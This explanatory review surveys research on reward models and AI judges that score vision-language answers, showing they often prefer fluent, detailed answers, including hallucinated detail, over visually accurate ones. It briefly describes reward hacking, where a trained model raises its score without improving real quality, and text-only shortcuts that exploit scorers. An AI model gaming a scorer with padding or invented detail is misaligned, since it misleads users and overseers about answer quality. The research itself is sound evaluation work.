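# When Reward Models and AI Judges Prefer Fluent, Detailed Answers to Visually Accurate Ones

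## How answers about images are scored

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and signs, and answer questions about documents. Most of these questions have many acceptable answers, so developers who want to compare or improve models often have no answer key to check against. Human annotators can judge which answer is better, but they are slow and expensive, so developers now give much of this judging to other models.

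Two kinds of model score answers about images. A reward model is trained on labelled examples of better and worse answers to give new answers a numerical score. A judge is a general vision-language model that a developer prompts to rate an answer or choose between two. Here, "scorer" means either kind. Several studies have found that scorers tend to prefer long, detailed or polished answers to shorter ones that match the image better. This preference matters because developers use the scores to rank and train models.

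### Preference pairs and reward models

The basic data for scoring are preference pairs, each made up of an image, a question about it, two answers, and a label marking the better answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the image is a photograph of a park bench and the question asks for the name of the park. Answer A says that no name is visible. Answer B gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench. The photograph shows no such inscription, and human annotators preferred A.

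Developers usually build a reward model from an existing vision-language model, whose last layer predicts the next word. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) replaced that layer in InternVL2-8B, an open model, with a linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes adding such a layer as the most common design for text reward models. The number, written r(v, q, a), is the score of answer a to question q about image v.

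The scores acquire a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. With a⁺ for the preferred answer and a⁻ for the rejected one, it minimises the average over all pairs of

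$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(v,q,a^{+}) - r(v,q,a^{-})\big)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model gives the honest answer about the bench a score of 1.5 and the made-up name a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the honest answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent, and the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 27 percent and the loss 1.31, and training would push the scores towards the right order. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would change neither. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this difference as the log odds of the preference.

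The image appears in this formula only as an input. The loss falls whenever the model finds a feature that separates preferred from rejected answers, and it falls just as much if that feature is entirely in the wording. If the preferred answers in a dataset are usually longer, a model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores. A pattern like this, which predicts the preferred answer without the image, is called a text-only shortcut. The usual test of a reward model may not expose it. Developers report accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score (guessing gives 50 percent). A shortcut that works on the training pairs will often work on held-out pairs from the same source.

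### Prompted judges

A judge receives the image, the question, one or more answers and written instructions, then writes a verdict, often after a short explanation. It needs no training on preference pairs, since its preferences come from its general training and the prompt. A developer can therefore change the criteria by editing the instructions, whereas a reward model would need new data or further training.

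Reward models and judges also differ in how many answers they process at once. The standard reward model scores each answer in a separate pass, so it cannot compare candidates directly. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) tries to remove this limitation by scoring all candidates together. A judge in a pairwise test receives both answers together, so it can check one against the other, but the text of a wrong answer is also in its input when it evaluates the right one.

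Some systems combine the two approaches. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the field towards "generative" reward models, which train on preference pairs but write their verdict as text. In the simplest version, the loss is the negative log probability of the correct letter, A or B. Newer versions write their reasoning first.

Judges can also rate answers on a scale, but in early tests they were worse at this than at comparing two answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of 2023, against human labels. GPT-4V agreed with people on 77 percent of pairs, excluding ties, but its ratings from 1 to 5 had a correlation of only 0.49 with human ratings. Gemini-Pro-Vision, a Google model of the same period, rated most answers about 4. Much of the later evidence on bias therefore comes from pairwise comparisons.

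### Where the scores go

To build a leaderboard, an organiser runs several vision-language models on the same image questions and has a judge rate their answers or pick winners in head-to-head comparisons. The organiser then ranks the models from these results, sometimes using Elo ratings. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that Elo ratings rest on the same Bradley-Terry model as the reward loss. If the judge favours detailed answers, models that write them rank higher.

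In **best-of-n selection**, the policy (the model that writes the answers) produces n answers to one question, and the system keeps the one the scorer rates highest. This does not change the policy. A larger n produces better candidates, but it also raises the chance that one of them is a bad answer that the scorer overrates.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the scorer scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because training may raise the score without improving what it was meant to measure, a failure called reward hacking.

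**Direct preference optimization** trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting policy. A scorer still affects the result if developers used it to label the pairs.

### Five properties of an answer

When a scorer prefers the wrong answer, several explanations are usually available, because the properties that might have attracted it tend to occur together:

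- Length is the number of words or tokens.
- Informativeness is how much an answer adds to a minimal reply in the way of explanation, facts, context or examples, whether or not the additions are true.
- Fluency is how well the text reads: its grammar, organisation and polish.
- Confident tone is the absence of hedges such as "appears to be" or "I cannot tell".
- Visual fidelity is how far the claims in the answer agree with what the image shows.

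*JudgeProfile* (2026), which studies judges of plain text, also treats such properties separately, listing verbosity, detail level, readability and assertiveness as different attributes. In practice, an answer can become longer without becoming more informative. To study informativeness at equal length, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and extra words that added no information.

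Extra information can be a good reason to prefer an answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two answers correctly read from a bar chart that Shaun Alexander leads the Seattle Seahawks in career touchdowns with 112. GPT-4V preferred the one that added that Steve Largent comes second with 101, because of that extra detail. Hallucinated detail, which the image does not support, is a problem because it reads just like supported detail. A chart in Zou and colleagues' collection shows the number of likes on a TikTok account. The answers "5,200 million likes" and "5.2 million likes" are equally fluent and confident, so a reader has to check the chart to know that the first is correct.

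Fidelity is the only one of the five properties that can't be judged without the image. Zou and colleagues checked this indirectly for informativeness by asking human annotators and GPT-4o, both shown only the text, which of two answers was more informative. On samples of 100 pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 91 and 94 percent of the time.

The usual instructions to judges mix criteria that require the image with criteria that don't. They come from a text-only prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Chen and colleagues used a close variant for images. The table applies the five criteria that Zou and colleagues discuss to the two answers about the bench.

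| Criterion | Needs the image? | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | A, no name visible |
| Helpfulness | No, if it means apparent helpfulness | B, invented name |
| Relevance | No | B slightly, since it gives the name that the question asks for |
| Depth | No | B |
| Level of detail | No | B |

Four of the five criteria lean towards B, the answer with the invented detail, and the prompt gives them no weights, so a judge that simply tallied them would choose B. The entry for helpfulness is qualified because a false park name helps nobody, and a judge that applied helpfulness in that sense would have to check the picture first. Fluency and confident tone are not on the list, so any influence they have on a verdict falls outside the prompt's criteria. The 2023 prompt tells the judge to ignore length but also to reward level of detail, which usually takes more words.

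*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reproduces a prompt for Chatbot Arena data that allows for images and has the judge write its own answer before looking for mistakes in the candidate answers. The prompt instructs the judge to treat concision as a merit, but ends by having it identify important information the answers lack.

### The park bench

Zou and colleagues gave the bench photograph, the question and both answers to a vision-language model acting as judge, with the same rubric that the human annotators had. The judge chose Answer B, which invented a name for the park, because only B offered something specific. They then asked the same model the original question directly, and it replied that the image contained no sign identifying the park, which is essentially Answer A. They do not name the model in this example.

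The model read the photograph correctly a moment later, so an inability to read the image cannot explain the verdict. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges can recognise such conflicts with the image but still give informativeness far more weight. Two of their other cases, with named models, suggest a slightly different explanation, that judges repeat false details from the answers they are comparing. One question asked what was written at the top of the left page of an open book. The correct answer gave just the heading. The wrong one described both pages at length, moved the heading to the right page and put a photo caption in its place. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the long answer and also said the heading was on the right, but when asked directly, it placed the heading on the left. In the other case, Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model, marked down an accurate caption of a cat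 on a laptop for leaving out the laptop's silver colour, a detail taken from the rival caption. The laptop was black, as the model reported when it described the image itself.

In both examples, the judge's explanation repeats the error in the answer it preferred. The judge may have detected the conflict with the image but given it little weight, or it may have accepted the detailed answer's claims without checking them. The examples can't show which happened, but the remedy depends on it. A judge that discounted the conflict needs to give visual accuracy more weight, while one that never checked the claims needs to process the image before the candidate answers.

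Hand-picked cases also cannot show how common the error is. To measure this, Zou and colleagues define informativeness bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is more informative, minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is less informative. A judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of pairs would score zero. GPT-4o scored 59 percentage points on one benchmark. Length bias is calculated the same way, except that the pairs are sorted by whether the better answer is longer or shorter.

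### A precedent from text-only models

The suspicion that scorers reward how an answer looks is older than the work on images. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning on three preference datasets to train chat models based on Llama-7B, a small and now outdated Meta model. They then repeated the training with the learned reward model replaced by a formula based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Models trained with the length formula beat the starting model in 56 percent of comparisons on web questions, 59 percent on technical questions and 64 percent on dialogue, where 50 percent would mean no gain. Models trained with the learned reward models won 58, 58 and 63 percent. So a reward that ignored content reproduced most of the apparent benefit of preference training. The comparisons came from simulated annotators running on OpenAI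 models, which may have favoured long answers themselves, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48, 57 and 52 percent, even though on web questions and dialogue those answers were longer than the ones from the models trained with the formula. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged padding and encouraged fuller description. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026), nobody has run a clean equivalent for vision-language models, though DatologyAI is a company that curates training data and has an interest in short answers.

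## What human votes and preference datasets reward

If the people who supplied the preference labels favoured longer and richer answers, a scorer that favours them too may simply be reproducing its data. The labels come mainly from datasets that developers build for training and from websites where visitors vote between two answers.

### Length in three training datasets

Li and colleagues compared answer lengths in three preference datasets and found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8 percent of pairs in RLHF-V, 59.8 percent in VLFeedback and 31.5 percent in POVID. Always picking the longer answer, without seeing the images, would therefore do better than chance on RLHF-V and VLFeedback and worse than chance on POVID. Much of this difference is probably due to how each dataset was built.

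| Dataset | Training questions | Answers per question | Where the label comes from | Preferred answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 5,265 | 2 | People corrected the errors in a model's answer | 67.8% |
| VLFeedback | 79,258 | 4 | GPT-4V assessed the answers | 59.8% |
| POVID | 16,336 | 2 | The makers inserted hallucinated details into a standard answer | 31.5% |

POVID uses the standard answer as the preferred one and the altered copy as the rejected one. The inserted details usually make the false version longer, and Li and colleagues found that they often describe things the question had not asked about. POVID therefore also has a text-only shortcut, in which extra description marks the rejected answer. Always picking the shorter answer would be right on up to 68.5 percent of POVID pairs, about as often as always picking the longer one would be right on RLHF-V. Reward models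 trained on these datasets pick up such patterns.

None of the three percentages measures how often people chose the longer of two answers. In RLHF-V, the length difference comes from annotators editing faulty answers, with the corrected version counted as the preferred one. If they replaced vague or false phrases with fuller, accurate ones, the answers became both longer and more faithful to the image. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V chose among several answers, so the 59.8 percent may partly reflect GPT-4V's preference for detail, which a reward model trained on the data would learn.

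### Public votes

Evidence about people's own choices comes from public voting. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, released 30,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor puts a question to two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The votes date from February to September 2024 and cover 17 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To estimate how much style mattered, Chou and colleagues added style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

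$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here β is each model's general strength, z is the normalised difference between the two answers in a style feature such as length, and γ is the weight of that feature in the votes. Since every model has its own β, a positive weight for length means longer answers win more often than would be expected from their models' strength.

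Length had the largest weight of any style feature overall, and it mattered most in captioning, where users ask only for a description of the image. Its weight was 0.27 overall, rising to 0.46 for captioning, 0.36 for creative writing and 0.30 for humour. It was lower for homework problems (0.19) and for identifying objects, places or people (0.17). When two models are equally strong and their answers differ by one unit of normalised length, the longer answer has a 61 percent chance of winning in captioning and 57 percent overall. Formatting influenced captioning votes much less, with a weight of 0.07 for bold text and slightly negative weights for lists and headers.

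Chou and colleagues suspect that votes on captions depend on style because models usually get the main subject right, leaving voters little else to judge. As evidence, they note that voters marked both answers as bad in only 11 percent of captioning comparisons, compared with 31 percent for homework. But voters who skim a long description and miss its errors would also rarely mark it as bad, so the low figure fits either explanation.

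The mix of questions also skews a leaderboard built from all the votes towards the tasks in which length matters most. Captioning, humour and creative writing made up a larger share of the voted comparisons than of ordinary conversations on the site, which more often involved homework, code and diagrams.

On 100 comparisons, excluding ties, voters agreed with PhD-student experts 72 percent of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (77 percent). This is good evidence that the votes were not careless. It is weaker evidence that they were accurate, because the experts also labelled by preference, and both groups could have missed the same false detail. Chou and colleagues stress that their data measure preference, not factual accuracy.

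*WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) provides a rougher check from an earlier site, with 8,076 votes collected up to May 2024. On a sample of 100, users and experts agreed 72.5 percent of the time. The paper reports separate Elo ratings for descriptive and recognition questions, as well as the average answer length of 21 models on a related set of 500 questions. Eight of the eleven models that averaged at least 119 tokens per answer had a higher rating for description than for recognition, compared with three of the ten that averaged fewer than 100 tokens.

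LLaVA-NEXT-34B, an open model, averaged 165 tokens per answer, while Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision averaged 66. LLaVA-NEXT trailed Gemini by 69 points on recognition but led it by 63 on description. If voters preferred longer descriptions, that would explain the reversal, but so would LLaVA-NEXT being better at describing scenes than at identifying what was in them. Some of the other ratings rest on just a few hundred votes, so the comparison is only a hint.

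### Annotators with instructions about length

Public voters receive no guidance on what to reward, but *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave its annotators extensive guidance. Between October 2024 and February 2025, it collected 6,522 comparisons of detailed captions written by 14 vision-language models and by people. The annotators were graduate students in language processing, including four of the paper's authors, and spent an average of 142 seconds on each comparison.

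The guidelines asked annotators to judge captions on precision (agreement with the image) and informativeness (coverage of its important content), and to penalise hallucinated objects heavily. They also stated that longer captions are not inherently better, and that of two equally informative captions, the shorter is at least as good. When different annotators labelled the same 400 comparisons, they agreed on 78 percent. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differing views about which parts of an image matter.

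Even with these instructions, annotators tended to prefer the longer caption. Cheng and colleagues found that a rule that picks the longer caption matched 58.5 percent of the human labels, ties included. The table compares this rule with GPT-4o as judge and with a second human annotator. The last two columns group the caption pairs by whether the two models were far apart or close together in the human ranking.

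| Compared with the human label | All pairs | Models far apart | Models close together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 68.3% | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 74.0% | 55.7% |
| Longer caption wins | 58.5% | 67.2% | 52.1% |

On individual captions, GPT-4o beat the length rule by only about four points. It was much better than the length rule at ranking whole models, where its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.93, compared with 0.71 for a ranking by length. Moderate agreement with people on single pairs is therefore weak evidence that a judge has examined the image, since a rule that only counts words agrees with them almost as often.

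The length rule works best when one model is much stronger than the other, which suggests that stronger models also tend to write longer captions. If so, annotators could appear to favour length when they are just choosing the better caption. The table doesn't show how much of the effect this explains. The rule does 15 points worse on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, but agreement between annotators falls by 19 points, so the drop may only mean that close pairs are harder to judge.

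### Do people simply want more information?

The longer captions can be defended because Cheng and colleagues asked the models for detailed descriptions, and a description that covers more of the image does that job better. Their guidelines told annotators to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired person. In one example, Llama-3.2-90B described the figure in a mural as a woman in a blue robe, and GPT-4o described a possible deity or spiritual figure with a halo-like glow. The annotators preferred GPT-4o's caption because it gave more information about the mural, although "a woman" was also correct.

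The same annotators did not reward every addition. One caption for a photograph of a car showroom included the inference, based on the cars parked outside, that the dealership had a large inventory. The annotators called this baseless speculation and preferred a caption that described the car park, the trees and the partly cloudy sky. Both captions added details beyond the cars in the showroom, but those in the preferred caption were visible in the photograph.

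VisionArena offers a partial test of the defence, because Chou and colleagues also counted named entities, such as people and places, as a measure of how specific an answer is. If voters liked long captions for their specific content, this count should have a substantial weight in captioning, but its weight was 0.09, against 0.46 for length. When users asked a model to identify something, named entities had a weight of 0.25 and length 0.17. So voters do reward specifics when the question calls for them, but they like long captions for some other reason. However, the count is a poor measure of specificity in captions, because a detail like "a red leash trailing across the grass" is specific but contains no named entity.

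The defence therefore holds for coverage of the image, which people do want and a scorer could rightly learn to value, but not for hallucinated detail. A single vote can't distinguish a preference for coverage from acceptance of hallucinated detail, because a voter who picks a caption with six true details and one false one may have accepted the error for the sake of the true details or may have missed it.

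### Separate labels for each criterion

Annotators can judge each quality separately instead of casting one overall vote. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had nine PhD students in computer science compare pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, with three students assigned to each pair. For open-ended questions, the criteria were completeness, visual grounding, absence of hallucination, expressiveness and clarity. "Visual grounding" here rewards an answer for referring to things in the image, so a description with many visual references can do well even if some are wrong. Absence of hallucination comes closer to visual fidelity, though it also covers errors of general knowledge.

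These criteria favoured different answers when the task was to tell a comic panel as a story for blind readers. One answer recounted the dialogue and followed the instructions. The other added descriptions of the characters' hair and clothes but got their shirt colours wrong. The annotators preferred the first answer on completeness and absence of hallucination, and the second on visual grounding.

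Of the 299 open-ended pairs, 206 had at least one conflict, meaning annotators preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. Comparing the criteria two at a time gives 501 conflicts. In 71 of them the more complete answer had more hallucination, and in another 71 the more expressive answer did. The more complete answer did worse on visual grounding, meaning it pointed to fewer things, in only 42.

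These counts are not natural frequencies, because Xiong and colleagues discarded pairs on which three judge models agreed about overall quality and then mainly kept pairs with conflicts. They also removed most pairs in which one answer was much longer than the other, so the remaining conflicts show that completeness and accuracy can diverge even when the answers are similar in length.

Xiong and colleagues then gave judges the same task and told them to consider one criterion and ignore everything else. The table shows the percentage of human labels that each judge matched. The last column shows the percentage of conflicts in which the judge got both criteria right. Guessing would give 25 percent.

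| Judge | Completeness | Absence of hallucination | Expressiveness | Both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.9 | 75.7 | 58.6 | 38.5 |
| o3 | 66.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 42.7 |
| o4-mini | 76.1 | 65.8 | 69.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 65.8 | 76.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.5 | 58.6 | 71.0 | 35.5 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 56.9 | 29.8 | 50.3 | 14.2 |

The first four are OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o, the oldest, was ten points better at recognising the more expressive answer than at recognising the less hallucinated one. GPT-5 was 17 points better at recognising the less hallucinated answer, so findings about GPT-4o may not carry over to its successors. The comparison slightly disadvantages GPT-4o because it was one of the three models Xiong and colleagues used to filter out easy pairs.

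LLaVA-Critic-7B, an open model fine-tuned for judging, did far worse than guessing on hallucination, while its base model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, scored 43.1. A judge that kept rewarding the richer answer after being told to look only for errors would produce scores like these, because richness and accuracy so often conflict in this set. Three judges fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B all improved on visual grounding, but their hallucination scores stayed between 47 and 52 percent, close to the original model's 48 percent.

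Even the stronger judges had trouble judging each criterion separately. In about a third of the pairs where annotators favored different responses on different criteria, GPT-4o gave the same verdict on all of those criteria. When Xiong and colleagues asked for verdicts on all the criteria at once, the share of these conflicts that GPT-4o resolved correctly fell from 45 to 26 percent, while GPT-5's share rose from 39 to 44 percent.

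## Benchmark comparisons sorted by which answer says more

A judge that favours detail will look accurate whenever the more detailed answer is also the better one. To measure how much judges rely on this overlap, Zou and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) took answer pairs that people had already labelled and sorted them by whether the better answer was also the more informative one.

### Sorting the pairs

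Zou and colleagues used two benchmarks. They took 7,756 pairs of answers from the larger one, MLLM-as-a-Judge, which Chen and colleagues released in 2024. Its questions come from 14 datasets, which include captions, charts, maths problems and text in photographs. Six models of that period, including GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.6-34B, wrote the answers. Six of the benchmark's authors, who were told to ignore length, picked the better answers. The other benchmark, VL-RewardBench, has 1,247 pairs, some of them chosen to test for hallucination. Its makers kept only questions on which several small models had made errors, so low accuracy on it is partly a result of selection.

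GPT-4o then judged which answer in each pair was more informative. It received the question and both answers but not the image, with instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail and to ignore correctness. It had to pick one even if the two were about equally informative.

Call a pair aligned if people preferred the more informative answer, and misleading if they preferred the less informative one. Informativeness bias (IB) is then:

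$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{aligned}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{misleading}}$$

### GPT-4o as judge

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched the human choice in 85.3 percent of aligned pairs and 26.3 percent of misleading pairs, a bias of 59.0 points. In almost three-quarters of the misleading pairs, it chose the answer that people had rejected.

Its overall accuracy hides this, because only 32 percent of the pairs are misleading:

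$$0.68 \times 85.3 + 0.32 \times 26.3 \approx 66.4$$

If half the pairs were misleading, the same judge would score

$$0.50 \times 85.3 + 0.50 \times 26.3 = 55.8$$

Zou and colleagues tested this by randomly discarding pairs to change the mix of aligned and misleading ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy fell to around 55 percent, which they consider closer to the judges' real performance. That is debatable, because the share of misleading pairs in practice depends on which models are being compared, and it will be higher when one of them tends to embellish.

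The 66 percent is also lower than a simple rule would score. Always choosing the answer that GPT-4o had labelled more informative would be right on every aligned pair and wrong on every misleading one, giving 68 percent accuracy without using the image. None of the eight judges in the study beat that with an ordinary judging prompt. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model from 2025, came closest with 67.6 percent.

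### How much judges differ

The table gives the results for five judges on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The last column repeats the half-and-half calculation for each of them.

| Judge | Aligned pairs | Misleading pairs | Informativeness bias | Length bias | Accuracy if half the pairs mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 | 55.8 |
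| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 | 56.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 | 59.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 | 53.9 |

LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open model from early 2024, had an even larger bias than GPT-4o, at 60.2 points. The results on VL-RewardBench were similar: 60.6 points for LLaVA-1.6-34B, 58.6 for GPT-4o, 55.4 for Llama and 31.6 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The newest judges tested for this bias date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for the models developers use as judges now.

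Phi-4-multimodal had the smallest bias, below 30 points on both benchmarks, but its accuracy on a balanced set would be the lowest of the five. It did no better than Gemini-2.5-Flash on misleading pairs and 11 points worse on aligned ones. A low bias indicates a good judge only if accuracy is high on both groups, since a judge that tossed a coin would have a bias of zero. Gemini-2.5-Flash comes closest to high accuracy on both, but its 39 percent on misleading pairs is still worse than guessing.

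Every judge had a smaller length bias than informativeness bias. Zou and colleagues put the difference at about 30 points or more, but the figures in their appendix range from 10 points for Phi-4-multimodal to 31 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A substantial informativeness bias remained when the two answers were nearly equal in length.

Zou and colleagues recalculated each bias on 160 random subsets of the data to check that the results did not depend on a few unusual pairs, and found little variation. A sampling accident is therefore unlikely, but this check would not reveal a systematic error in the labels.

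### What the image added

Zou and colleagues also ran the judges without the image to measure how much it improved their accuracy. For GPT-4o, the image added 0.99 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge (66.45 percent with it, 65.46 without) and 3.20 points on VL-RewardBench (61.12 percent with it, 57.92 without). Across the six judges tested this way, the gain ranged from −1.0 to 2.9 points on the first benchmark and from 1.9 to 4.0 on the second. The −1.0 was for LLaVA-1.6-34B, which was slightly more accurate without the image.

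Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are nearly blind to images. Their averages combine the two groups of pairs, however, and for every judge on both benchmarks, the image helped more on misleading pairs than on aligned ones. They chart this difference without giving the numbers, but they also report that removing the image increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. That bias is the accuracy on aligned pairs minus the accuracy on misleading pairs, so its increase equals the image's extra benefit on misleading pairs. They present the two results as separate evidence that informativeness distracts judges from the image, although one follows from the other by subtraction.

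A small average gain can therefore hide how much a judge uses the image. Suppose that adding the image raises a judge's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge by 1 point and lowers its bias by 10 points. Because 32 percent of the pairs are misleading, accuracy must have risen by 7.8 points on those and fallen by 2.2 on the aligned pairs. The image would be changing some of the judge's verdicts, but the changes would mostly cancel out in the average, because in aligned pairs the text alone already points to the right answer.

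### How reliable are the labels?

GPT-4o both labelled informativeness and served as a judge, which creates a risk of circularity. The labelling used four of the five criteria in the usual judging prompt, so any quirk in how GPT-4o evaluates answers would affect both the sorting and the verdicts. This is less worrying because its labels closely matched those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88 on the other. Judges from other companies also had large biases, so GPT-4o agreeing with itself cannot be the main cause, though it may have inflated GPT-4o's own 59-point bias.

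However, the annotators and GPT-4o worked from the same instructions, which don't quite match the study's definition of informativeness. The criteria include depth and detail, but also conciseness, explained as avoiding unnecessary details. The high agreement shows that GPT-4o applied the instructions much as people did, but not whether the label always went to the answer that added more.

The labels for the better answer are a bigger concern. The measure treats human choices as correct, so people have a bias of zero by definition. Yet Zou and colleagues found many mistakes in the original labels. Before testing, they reviewed the pairs by hand and corrected the mistakes they noticed, but they do not report how many labels they changed. In one of their four published examples, the question is how many flags are visible in a street. The original annotators preferred an answer that counted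 27, while Zou and colleagues favoured one that said there were too many to count. A change like this probably turns an aligned pair into a misleading one, and a judge that prefers the exact count then appears more biased. The correction looks reasonable, since the photograph evidently shows far more than 27 flags, but the people who made such corrections also proposed the bias.

Even random labelling mistakes would create some apparent bias, because aligned pairs are in the majority. If annotators mislabelled a random 10 percent of 1,000 pairs, of which 750 were truly aligned and 250 truly misleading, 75 aligned pairs would end up in the misleading group and 25 misleading pairs in the aligned group. The misleading group would then have 300 pairs, a quarter of them wrongly labelled, while the aligned group would have 700 pairs with only 25 wrong labels. A perfect judge would appear to score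 75 percent on the misleading group and 96 percent on the aligned group, a bias of 21 points, even with no preference for detail. Such mistakes probably account for part of the measured gap. They can't account for most of GPT-4o's gap, because a perfect judge would score 26 percent on misleading pairs only if about three-quarters of their labels were wrong.

Another approach compares a judge's preferences with people's own instead of treating people as neutral. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that includes text models such as Llama-3.3-70B, does this for length. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than the human annotators did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. When the annotators called a tie but the judge still chose a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time. Because the annotators considered neither answer better, a difference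 in quality can't explain the judge's choice in these cases.

Misleading pairs also differ in what was wrong with the more informative answer. Zou and colleagues treat visual correctness as the deciding factor in all of them, but one of their examples does not fit. The question was what fills a balloon that a boy is holding. One answer was a light gas, while the other gave more information but never identified what was inside. The second answer lost because it didn't answer the question, and a judge that chose it would not necessarily have overlooked anything in the picture. The measured bias therefore includes some failures that have little to do with visual accuracy.

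### Poor eyesight as an explanation

Weak vision could produce the same gap as a preference for detail over truth. Suppose a judge always rejects an answer when it detects an error, but detects the error in only three out of ten misleading pairs. In the other seven, it finds no error in either answer, so it follows the rest of its instructions and chooses the more informative one. It would score 30 percent on misleading pairs and close to 100 percent on aligned pairs, a bias of about 70 points, without ever choosing a more detailed answer after detecting an error in it. Developers could improve such a judge by giving it better vision.

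Zou and colleagues argue that judges do see the errors. Their examples include the park bench, the open book, the cat on a laptop, and a photograph of a motorcyclist with a cigarette in his mouth. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, comparing two descriptions of the motorcyclist, favoured the one that put the cigarette in his hand and said there was no clear evidence that it was in his mouth. Given the original task of writing a question whose answer is "cigarette", it produced one about what the man was holding in his mouth.

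Zou and colleagues do not report how often each judge answers the questions in the misleading pairs correctly when asked directly, so their results do not show how often a judge fails on an image it can read. They did test a variant in which the judge first answered the question itself and then compared the two candidates with its own answer. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on misleading pairs only from 26.3 to 31.8 percent. If GPT-4o usually knew the right answer, this step should have helped more, unless the model also gave its own answer little weight. The small improvement suggests that poor vision accounts for some of the gap.

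### Length in other studies

Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro-Vision gave longer answers higher ratings, though this may be partly because better models write longer answers. They then had GPT-4 lengthen the answers without changing their intent. GPT-4V rated the longer versions 0.6 points higher on average, and Gemini-Pro-Vision rated them 0.75 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5. But GPT-4 lengthened the answers without seeing the images, so it may have added new claims, true or false, as well as more words. Developers have long since replaced both judges.

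*Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) studied 13 small open models as judges of answers about charts. The judges compared answers and captions written by Gemini-1.0-Pro and Claude-3-Haiku. Verdicts from two larger models, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, counted as correct. Ten of the judges followed the output format well enough to be tested for length bias, meaning whether their wrong choices correlated with answer length. The table shows five of these ten, with agreement averaged over three chart tasks.

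| Judge | Agreement with the reference verdicts (%) | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 78.6 | 76.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 75.4 | 71.8 |
| XGen-MM-3.8B | 72.6 | 64.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 70.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.8 | 21.5 |

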